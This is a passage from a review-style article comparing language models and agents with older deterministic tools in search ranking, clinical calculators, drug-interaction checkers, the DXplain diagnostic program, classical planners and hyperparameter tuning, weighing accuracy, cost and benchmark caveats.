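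Hsu and colleagues also built a new agent that can page through up to 1,000 results. With GPT-5 and the tuned BM25, it scored 74.6% on the full benchmark. An earlier GPT-5 agent had scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with embeddings. The new result shows that the earlier BM25 agent was a weak baseline, so the 14.7-point gap isn't good evidence that embeddings are far better. The new result doesn't show that BM25 is better either, because the researchers tuned it on questions from the benchmark and didn't try embeddings in the new agent.

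A more basic limit of grep is the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to 200,000 by adding irrelevant ones, their agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and it made more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000 documents, it answered only 37.5% of the questions.

Zeng and colleagues had an agent write queries with AND, OR and NOT, and used BM25 to rank the documents that matched. On a collection the size of Wikipedia, this agent got 71.7% of answers right, compared with 71.6% for one that searched with BM25 and embeddings together. Building the keyword index took 1.3 hours, while building both indexes took 52 hours. When the researchers removed the passages that contained the answers, the keyword agent gave an unsupported wrong answer 8% of the time, compared with 13% for the other agent, perhaps because an empty result is a clearer sign that the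 answer is missing than a list of loosely related passages. However, the keyword agent needs a capable model, and with a small one it trailed by about three points.

### What an agent adds to a single search

Most of these experiments compare one agent with another, so they don't show whether someone with an ordinary search engine should add an agent. There is good evidence that adding one can improve the quality of the results.

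Turnbull tested this on a public set of Amazon shopping queries, using nDCG, a ranking score that reaches 1 when the most relevant results come first. BM25 scored 0.289 and an embedding search scored 0.314. An agent running GPT-5 with both search tools scored 0.453, without any training on the shop's data. Part of that increase came from the second tool and the choice of model. An agent running the smaller GPT-5 mini, with BM25 as its only search tool, scored 0.385, about a third higher than BM25 without an agent.

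Little of this gain came from repeated searching. The agents typically used each tool about once, then reordered up to 20 results, so the gain probably came from interpreting what the shopper wanted and identifying which products fit. When Turnbull required GPT-5 mini to make at least four searches without repeating any, its score with both tools rose from 0.410 to 0.429.

On MS MARCO, a dataset of questions and text passages, the agents did not improve on the embedding search. Turnbull suggests two reasons. The embedding model had been trained on MS MARCO, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have on a company's own documents. Also, a language model can identify whether a product is a pipe coupler, but it may not be able to identify which passage correctly answers a question if it couldn't answer the question itself.

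The first reason may matter more, because agents have improved rankings on other collections of text. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, compared a single embedding search with an agent that could use the same search repeatedly. With Claude Opus 4.5, nDCG on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 64.4 to 69.2 on business documents, and from 38.3 to 50.8 on queries that require reasoning, such as finding a theorem that helps with a mathematics problem.

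But the agents took an average of 107 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 seconds for the single search, and read about 764,000 tokens per query, which would cost $0.76 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. A lawyer looking for a precedent might accept that price and a two-minute wait, but a shopper looking for a pipe coupler wouldn't. Turnbull's agents searched far less and should be quicker, but Turnbull leaves open whether an agent could be fast enough for a shop's search bar.

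A single model call can capture some of the benefit. Xue and colleagues used a language model to predict which function names, file names and error messages the relevant code might contain, and added these to the BM25 query. On 472 descriptions of software issues, this raised nDCG from 0.498 to 0.613, compared with 0.532 for embedding search. Adding the same words to the embedding query helped much less. The model's training data may have included these public projects, so the method might work less well on private code. On a separate set of 539 queries, BM25 with the added words scored 0.534 and embedding search 0.533, while combining the two gave 0.578.

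The comparison also depended on how the researchers set up BM25. On the original issue descriptions, the embedding search led by 0.121 when BM25 searched the short chunks that suit embeddings, but by only 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files.

The model call costs money on every query, whereas most of the cost of an embedding index comes from building and updating it. Xue and colleagues therefore suggest using the model call for code that people rarely search and an embedding index for code they search often.

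## Calculators, lookup tables and a diagnostic program against language models

Doctors have long used tools that, like keyword search, always return the same output for the same input. A clinical calculator turns a patient's measurements into a score, a drug-interaction checker looks up combinations of medicines in a database, and a diagnostic program ranks diseases by how well they fit a list of findings. A language model can attempt all three jobs from a doctor's notes, whereas the older tools usually need a person to read the notes and enter the facts.

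### How a model can get a score wrong

The HEART score estimates how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a heart attack or similar event soon. It gives zero to two points for each of five items. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old man whose score works out as follows.

| Item | What the note shows | Points |
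|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | 0 |
| ECG (heart tracing) | Normal | 0 |
| Age | 47, in the band from 45 to 64 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol | 2 |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | More than three times the normal limit | 2 |
| Total | | 5 |

The note lists atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and the reader has to infer from it that the man has high cholesterol. The language model that Zhong and colleagues used didn't make this connection, so it counted only two risk factors and gave one point for them instead of two, for a total of 4.

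*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main types of error. A model can take the wrong value from the notes, as here. It can use the wrong rule, for example by giving two points for two risk factors. Or it can get the arithmetic wrong. A calculator prevents the last two types, as long as the user picks the right calculator and its developers programmed it correctly. It can't prevent the first, because it works with whatever the user enters.

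A language model can get a rule subtly wrong. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates kidney function in men as (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is a waste product in the blood. For an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, this gives 53 × 48 / 100.8 = 25.2 mL per minute. A model that used the ideal weight for his height, 59.6 kg, would get 31.3. That error would move the result above 30, a common threshold below which drug doses are reduced.

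### Clinical calculations with and without tools

Khandekar and colleagues built their benchmark from 55 popular calculators on MDCalc, a website that many clinicians use. Each of the 1,047 questions gives a patient note and names the value to compute. Point scores must match exactly, while most formula results may be off by up to 5%. The best model in 2024, GPT-4, got 21% right when it answered immediately, 38% when it reasoned step by step, and 51% when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator. Without the example, more than half of the errors came from not knowing the formula or rules.

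The answer key had errors too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out that GPT-4 extracted the values used to calculate the reference answers, although Khandekar and colleagues had medical professionals check them. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found over 20 errors in the calculators' code. Because of one misspelled word, an index of chronic illness gave patients no points for liver disease. A bug like this produces the same wrong answer every time. Most of the newer results below use a corrected version of the benchmark with 1,100 questions.

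Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model has memorised formulas, which no doctor needs to do. Adding the formula to the prompt raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run code in both conditions, so most of the gain probably came from the formula. GPT-5.2, which also had search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong under its best prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates from this that GPT-5.2 would score at least 95% overall, although GPT-5.2 never attempted the other 902.

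*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with an ordinary calculator. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, the right formula and values, and it either did the arithmetic itself or wrote a short program to do it. They compared the model with a library of 22 hand-written calculators given the same values.

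| Accuracy | On the 440 questions the library covers | On all 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model does the arithmetic | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Model writes a program | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| Hand-written calculators | 100% | 40.0% |

The calculators were the most accurate where they applied and gave no answer elsewhere. Calculators also produced the benchmark's reference answers, which makes their perfect score less impressive. When the model had to find the values in the notes before passing them to the library, the library still got 97.5% of its 440 questions right. But none of the 22 calculators computes a point score like HEART, where much of the difficulty is in interpreting the notes.

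Writing code doesn't help a model that has the wrong formula. When Qwen2.5-32B had to recall the formulas and find the values itself, its programs got only 44.7% of all the questions right. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell et al., 2025) compared a code tool with purpose-built calculators. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the calculators did better, cutting wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on GPT models.

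The obvious drawback of purpose-built calculators is having to write them. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look up the rules for all 55 calculators, write a program for each, test it on eight examples and repair it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each note and filled in the values. This hybrid scored 86.7%, against 69.5% for Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly. In February 2026, Anthropic had reported 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model, using a general code tool.

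Eighty of the hybrid's 146 errors involved a wrong value from the notes. In the other 66, the values were right and the mistake came later, usually in the program or in how it rounded or presented the result. One program checked drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and converted a dose to 4.89 mg of another steroid instead of 6.03 mg. Like the frame bug in the clinic's download script, this error is easy to fix once someone notices it, and the fix applies to every later patient. A hospital could realistically have a pharmacist check 55 short programs, but not the working behind every answer a model gives.

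A model that is given a calculator may not use it well. In *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), some models improved considerably with code and calculator tools, and others got worse. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro Preview missed 44 questions that it had answered correctly without them. In 13 of these, the tool returned the right result and the model submitted a different one. GPT-5.1 missed 54 such questions, and in 24 of them it never called a tool. These counts leave out the questions that each model answered correctly only when it had tools.

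Smaller models can learn to write a program instead of an answer. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained Llama 3 8B on the original benchmark to do this, which raised its accuracy from 33% to 54%.

Newer models may still calculate poorly in more realistic settings. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on each stage of real-world clinical scenarios. The systems averaged 0.77 out of 1 for identifying the clinical information but 0.39 for calculation, where the best system, OpenEvidence, reached 0.62. High scores on MedCalc-Bench may therefore be a poor predictor of how well models calculate in practice.

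In most clinics now, a doctor reads the notes and types the values into MDCalc. The library with correct values is roughly equivalent to that doctor making no mistakes. A doctor who has just examined the patient already knows most of what the HEART score requires, so a language model would save little time. It could save much more if someone wanted scores for thousands of old records.

### Chatbots against drug-interaction databases

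In most studies that compare language models with drug-interaction checkers, one of the systems being compared also supplies the answer key.

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* compared the chatbot with UpToDate, a medical reference service with an interaction checker, on patients in intensive care. UpToDate was the reference standard, so any disagreement counted as an error by ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 flagged 69.8% of the interactions that UpToDate flagged (its sensitivity), but it also raised an alert in 47.6% of the cases where UpToDate found no interaction (a specificity of 52.4%).

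When ChatGPT-5 raised an alert, UpToDate agreed 81.5% of the time, but this rate was high partly because interactions were common. The published rates imply that UpToDate found an interaction in about 75% of cases, so a program that flagged every case would have been right about 75% of the time, compared with 65.5% for ChatGPT-5 overall. On a ward where only 20% of cases had an interaction, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 27% of ChatGPT-5's alerts correct. In intensive care, when ChatGPT-5 found no interaction, UpToDate agreed only 36.7% of the time.

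These figures measure agreement with UpToDate, and the databases often disagree with each other. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* looked up 107 potential interactions involving blood thinners in three databases. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%, so Micromedex and Lexicomp must have rated at least 48 of the 107 differently. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* found similarly poor agreement on a common class of antidepressants, both about which interactions exist and about how serious they are.

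A chatbot that copied Lexicomp perfectly would thus look unreliable in a study that used Micromedex as its standard. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* lists Lexicomp and expert opinion among the usual reference standards for AI tools that assist clinical decisions. Running a second database on the same patients would help. If Micromedex also agreed with UpToDate in only about 65% of cases, ChatGPT-5 might be no worse a substitute than a rival database. A panel of pharmacists who judged each alert without knowing its source would be better still.

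Even so, I wouldn't replace a checker with a chatbot on this evidence. ChatGPT-5 barely distinguished the cases that UpToDate flagged from the ones it didn't, and disagreement between databases is unlikely to explain all of that. The study suggests using the chatbot to explain and interpret alerts, while the database would still raise them.

### A diagnostic program from the 1980s

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital built the diagnostic program DXplain in the 1980s and have updated it since. It contains profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and covers about 6,100 clinical findings, such as symptoms and abnormal blood results. The user enters a patient's findings, and the program ranks the diseases that could explain them. It can also show which findings support each disease.

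*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The cases were over 20 years old but apparently unpublished, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training. Each system produced a ranked list of 25 possible diagnoses.

| Cases out of 36 | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
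|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Correct diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top five, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain did at least as well in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences in the first row came closest to significance, with P values of 0.09 against GPT-4 and 0.08 against Gemini. With 36 cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

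The models read the case descriptions directly, but DXplain needed eight doctors to prepare its input. Six from outside the DXplain team marked the findings in the text, with three working on each case. Two members of the DXplain team, who didn't know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two of the three had marked and translated them into the program's vocabulary. A busy doctor working alone would probably enter fewer findings and make more mistakes.

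This human help may not have contributed much medical judgement, however. The table shows DXplain's results when it received every finding. When it received only the findings the doctors considered relevant, it did slightly worse, listing the diagnosis in 18 cases without laboratory results and 23 with them. The doctors also agreed closely on what counted as a finding, with all three marking 91% of them. Extracting findings is therefore mostly clerical work, which a language model might do well. Feldman and colleagues report promising early results from trying this.

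The results also support using both kinds of tool together. If a case counts as solved when any version of the input produced the right diagnosis, DXplain solved 27 cases and GPT-4 solved 24, but together they solved 31. Adding Gemini brings the total to 33. Some of this gain comes from having longer lists, which a doctor would have to read. DXplain's developers could also find and correct the causes of some of its misses. For example, in a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the program gave too much weight to the pain having lasted three weeks.

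The ranking of the two kinds of system is now mainly of historical interest, because Feldman and colleagues ran the models in March 2024, more than a year before they published, and current models are far stronger. The researchers also work where DXplain was built, although they took reasonable precautions against bias. The study does show that in 2024 a program from the 1980s was still a serious competitor to language models, which a comparison of language models alone would have missed.

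Most people with symptoms have a search engine but not DXplain. In *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2*, Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues (2024) took 110 cases from German medical casebooks and rewrote them as a patient might describe them. A person without medical training searched Google for the symptoms, read the first ten results and picked up to five likely diagnoses. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2023, and two physicians scored all the answers from 1 to 5.

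GPT-4's median score for diagnosis was 4.5, compared with 4.0 for Google, and the difference was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 scored 4.25, which wasn't significantly better than Google. The Google search was deliberately naive, and the searcher didn't look up any diagnosis in more detail, though a worried patient probably would. Google still did better in at least one case, a rare muscle and skin disease called dermatomyositis, which all the language models missed.

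Sandmann and colleagues also saw the models' answers change in one case. For a tumour that raises blood pressure, both GPT models recommended two suitable drugs but didn't warn that taking them in the wrong order can raise blood pressure further. When the researchers asked the same model versions again later, the answer gave the right order. DXplain would change its answer only if someone changed the program or the findings entered into it. The researchers entered the patients' descriptions themselves, so the study can't show how well people do when they describe their own symptoms to a chatbot. A later trial with members of the public tested this.

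Newer diagnostic systems do much better, but in a comparison with physicians rather than with a diagnostic program. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published that month in *Science*, in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. I expect such a system would beat DXplain too, but the study doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if the physicians had entered their findings into DXplain.

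## Planning and tuning algorithms against language models

Computer scientists wrote specialised algorithms for planning and tuning long before language models existed. A planning algorithm finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a tuning algorithm searches for the settings that make another program work best. Comparing these algorithms with language models is easier than comparing chatbots with drug-interaction databases, because a separate program can check a plan or score a set of settings. The best language models have matched the best planners on one demanding benchmark. In tuning, the older algorithms still did better when researchers allowed hundreds of attempts.

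### How a planner delivers a package

A planning task lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the possible actions, usually in a formal language called PDDL. Each action has conditions and effects. Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, the package has to reach Marseille, and the only road goes through Lyon. The package can be loaded only if the truck is in the same city, and afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer in the city. One plan is to load the package, drive to Lyon, drive to Marseille and unload the package.

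This task has only 12 possible states, because the truck can be in three places and the package can be in any of those places or in the truck. With 20 cities, two trucks and ten packages, there are more than 10 quadrillion. A planner can't check them all, so it estimates how far each state it reaches is from the goal and explores the ones that seem closest first.

A common way to estimate the distance is to assume that actions never undo anything, so a truck that has left Paris still counts as being there. This makes the estimate easy to calculate. At the start of the example, the planner can load the package or drive to Lyon without it. The estimate is three more steps after loading, but four after driving off empty, because the truck then has to go back. The planner therefore tries loading first.

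Fast Downward, a widely used planner, combines this kind of estimate with landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in any successful plan (Goebel and Zips, 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*). In the example, one landmark is that the package is in the truck. The planner first looks for any plan that works, then uses the remaining time to look for a shorter or more efficient one.

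Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program called VAL steps through the plan, confirms that each action's conditions hold, updates the state, and checks that the final state meets the goal. It would reject a plan that unloaded the package before loading it. A language model's plans may be invalid, unlike a planner's, which are valid by design, so this check is important for a fair comparison. It also makes a model's mistakes less harmful, because the user can discard an invalid plan before anyone acts on it.

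### From failing simple puzzles to matching the planners

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, which became a standard test of whether language models can plan. Its block-stacking tasks had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Models of the time couldn't solve even these small tasks reliably, and they failed almost completely when researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones. Several researchers concluded that language models can't plan, and some proposed using them only alongside a program that checks or finds the plans.

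By early 2025 the models had improved but were still well behind Fast Downward. Goebel and Zips tested nine models on 93 tasks from planning competitions between 2000 and 2014. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in its extended reasoning mode, both solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, with a ten-minute limit, solved all but two tasks. The competition tasks were old and public, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

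Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reached a very different result in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some were far larger than anything in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model got the PDDL files and one attempt per task, with no tools. VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core, with 8 GiB of memory.

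Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none, while GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline.

| Tasks solved, out of 45 per domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
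| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total, out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

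Gemini's 11-task lead is best read as a draw, because it depends on which domains the researchers included. Without the sandwich tasks, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. The planner was well ahead on lifts, rovers and box-pushing and slightly ahead on deliveries. Gemini did best where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, as in making sandwiches or tightening nuts.

The comparison with a single planner also understates what the older tools can do, because the three planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested have different strengths. The highest planner scores in each domain add up to 253 solved tasks, so running all three planners on every task would solve at least that many, eight more than Gemini.

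Scrambling the names tests whether a model relies on what the words mean. A planner gets the same result whether an action is called "drive" or a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 245 to 231, whereas GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, for example identifying Sokoban from the grid and boxes, so familiarity may have helped it there. But it lost a total of only seven tasks in the four domains it never recognised. Its score on deliveries rose by four, and random names can't plausibly make a task easier, so scores can evidently move by a few tasks by chance when each task is attempted only once.

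### When a planner is still the better choice

The models used far more computing power than the planners, which often finished within seconds on one core. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $0.66, while half an hour on a rented processor core might cost two or three cents. With equal spending, the planners could have had many hours per task, though this might not have helped much because the number of states grows so quickly with task size.

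Price matters little for a plan that a company will use for months, but it matters for a lift that needs a new plan every few seconds. A language model would probably be too slow for the lift anyway.

The benchmark also accepted any valid plan, however long. On the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. Some planners can guarantee a shortest plan, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that offers this guarantee and gets its plans purely from a language model. A valid but long plan may not be good enough for a warehouse that pays for every kilometre its trucks drive.

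However, the benchmark supplied the tasks in PDDL, the planners' input language. Someone usually has to write the PDDL first, much as doctors had to translate case notes into DXplain's vocabulary. A language model can read a description in ordinary English, even an incomplete one, but the benchmark did not measure this ability.

Because checking a plan takes little computation, a user can combine the two approaches. Running Scorpion Maidu first and sending only the failures to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved at least 279 of the 360 tasks, judging from the domain scores, and most of those tasks would have cost almost nothing. Another approach is to have a model write a planning program for a whole domain. In *GenePlan* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised such programs. The resulting planners scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means finding the best known plan for every task, compared with 0.93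 for Fast Downward with 30 minutes per task. A simpler baseline that prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step scored 0.64, so much of the improvement probably came from the repeated revision.

Smaller models may still lack a planner's ability to identify the landmarks a plan has to pass through. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but hardly better at judging which states were reachable or which landmarks were necessary. Fast Downward calculates landmarks before it starts searching. The result doesn't show whether frontier models share this weakness, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores suggest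 that it is at least much less serious in them.

### How tuning algorithms learn

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training a machine-learning model, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch of examples. Good values are hard to predict, so people try a combination, train the model, check its score and try again. Each attempt is called a trial. The simplest automatic method, random search, picks combinations at random and keeps the one that scores best.

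The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, learns from earlier trials. It divides them into a good group and the rest, then favours values that are more common in the good group. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version in *AgentHPOBench*, in which the best 35% of trials count as good, so 20 trials give seven good ones and 13 others. Suppose the learning rate has four possible values, and 0.01 appears in four of the good trials and two of the others. TPE adds one to every count so that rare values still have some chance of being picked. The share of 0.01 is then 5/11 in the good group and 3/17 in the rest, a ratio of about 2.6. If 0.1 appears in none of the good trials and five of the others, its ratio is about 0.26. TPE is then ten times as likely to pick 0.01 as 0.1, except in the 15% of choices that it makes at random.

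CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches with a cloud of points, storing the cloud's centre, size and shape. It draws several combinations of settings from the cloud and trains a model with each. It then moves the centre towards the combinations that did best, changes the size, and stretches the cloud in directions that led to improvements. If high learning rates work well only with large batches, the cloud gradually tilts so that the two rise together.

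A language model can do the same job by reading a list of past trials and suggesting the next one. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* how this differs from TPE and CMA-ES, which start each job with no information about it but update the numbers that determine their next choice after every result. A language model starts with general knowledge about what usually works, but its weights stay fixed during the job, so new results change only the text in its prompt.

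### Three hundred trials on a small language model

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared the two approaches using autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent improves the training code of a small language model. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes on one graphics processor. Every method had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 full trials, and ran three times from different random starting points.

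Most methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, within fixed ranges, but one agent could rewrite the training code freely. The score measures how well the small model predicts new text, in bits per byte, and lower is better. Karpathy's starting settings scored about 0.991.

| Method | Average best score | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
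| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur (hybrid) with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC, another older algorithm | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro editing the code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
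| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

When the methods could change only the 14 settings, the older algorithms clearly won. TPE improved on the starting score by about 0.014, random search by 0.004, and the agent running Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, by less than 0.001. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how a combination of settings will score, did about as well as random search.

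Ferreira and colleagues emphasise memory failures, in which the small model or its batches are too large for the graphics processor's memory and the trial produces no result. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid such combinations. LLAMBO's model was given every past failure, but about half of the combinations it proposed still crashed.

But these failures can't explain the whole ranking. The Qwen agent that chose the 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, and it came last because it barely moved away from the starting settings. SMAC failed in 36% of its trials and still beat CMA-ES. A failed trial also took less than 30 seconds instead of five minutes, so random search still completed about 250 successful trials in its 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE. Frequent failures therefore seem to be mainly a sign that a method isn't learning from its results, and to account for only a small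 part of the performance it loses by not learning.

Redko and colleagues saw similar caution when three large open models tried to minimise mathematical functions without being told what the functions were. The models tended to search close to the best point they had found so far. On 48 standard test functions with five inputs, CMA-ES beat them by 35 to 13 on average. On 100 random functions with two inputs, the models won by 82 to 18. Staying close to the best point is a poor strategy only when the lowest point is far away, and the random functions had so many low points that heading downhill from almost anywhere gave a good result.

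### What free code editing changed

Letting the agent rewrite the code made it far more competitive, because it could then change the small model's design or training procedure, which the 14 settings did not allow. With the same Qwen model, the average score improved from 0.9904 to 0.9814 (lower is better). A very small model gained nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, wrote code that failed in about nine trials out of ten.

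Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, fell short of TPE. The difference was 0.0002, about a tenth of the usual variation between runs of either method, so the two effectively tied. But the conditions favoured the agent, which could make a much wider range of changes, and the 24 hours didn't include the time spent running the language model. A user who can get the same result from TPE, a free program that needs no language model, has little reason to pay for the agent.

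It is also a single task, and one where a language model's general knowledge should be unusually useful, because Karpathy's project is public and the small model resembles many others that people have written about.

### Fewer trials and later models

General knowledge helps most at the beginning, before an algorithm has any results to learn from. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) tested a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that read the training logs, proposed a change and kept it only if the score improved. In adapting a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the agent averaged 92.4% accuracy after about nine training runs, while TPE reached 92.2% after 20. Most of the agent's improvement came from its first proposal, which raised the learning rate and made other standard changes.

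On the task of predicting people's incomes from census data, the agent scored 0.9314 on average, where 1 is perfect, with about 13 trials. CMA-ES scored 0.9317 with 50 trials and TPE 0.9301. The agent's best run equalled CMA-ES, but using its best run favours the agent. Li acknowledges that differences below about 0.005 mean little with three runs per condition, so both tasks were ties on quality. The agent's advantage was that it needed fewer trials.

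Reading the logs may have been part of the reason. The high-income group in the census data is about a third the size of the other. A version of the agent that saw only past settings and scores almost ignored this imbalance in all three runs, while the full agent noticed and corrected for it. However, CMA-ES found an unusual combination of settings that no version of the agent tried. An agent's knowledge of what usually works can keep it from trying good but unexpected settings.

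In July 2026, Huai and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 30 tasks from recent research projects. Each method had only five trials. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting settings, and 1 means matching the project's published or documented result.

| | Score of the last trial | Score of the best of five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
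| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

The headline results score each method by its last trial, which makes the agents look much better than the algorithms. But people tuning a model can use the best settings they tried, and random search isn't designed to end on a good combination. When each method was scored by its best trial, random search nearly tied with GPT-5.5 and beat most of the other language models in the study, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a substantial lead.

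Five trials are also too few to test TPE well. Before its last proposal, it has at most five results to learn from, including the starting settings, and its good group contains two of them. This makes it a weak baseline here, and it did slightly worse than random search. The agents could also read the task description, the logs and the published target score, which the algorithms can't use. This is an advantage of language models, so it is fair to include it when choosing between complete systems. The study therefore supports using a strong agent when only a handful of training runs are possible.

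With a few dozen trials, the agent's advantage seems to disappear again, even with a newer model. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, September 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent could edit both code and settings. After 50 trials on each of four datasets, it was 0.1% behind TPE, and it cost $20 to $50 per dataset.

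That is $0.40 to $1 per trial, which gives a rough idea of when an agent like Li's would pay for itself. On the film reviews, it made about nine training runs, 11 fewer than TPE. At those prices, the language model would cost about $4 to $9, so the agent would save money if each training run cost more than about 80 cents. Training a small model for a few minutes may well cost less than that, but training a large one can cost thousands of dollars.

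### Why the hybrid came first

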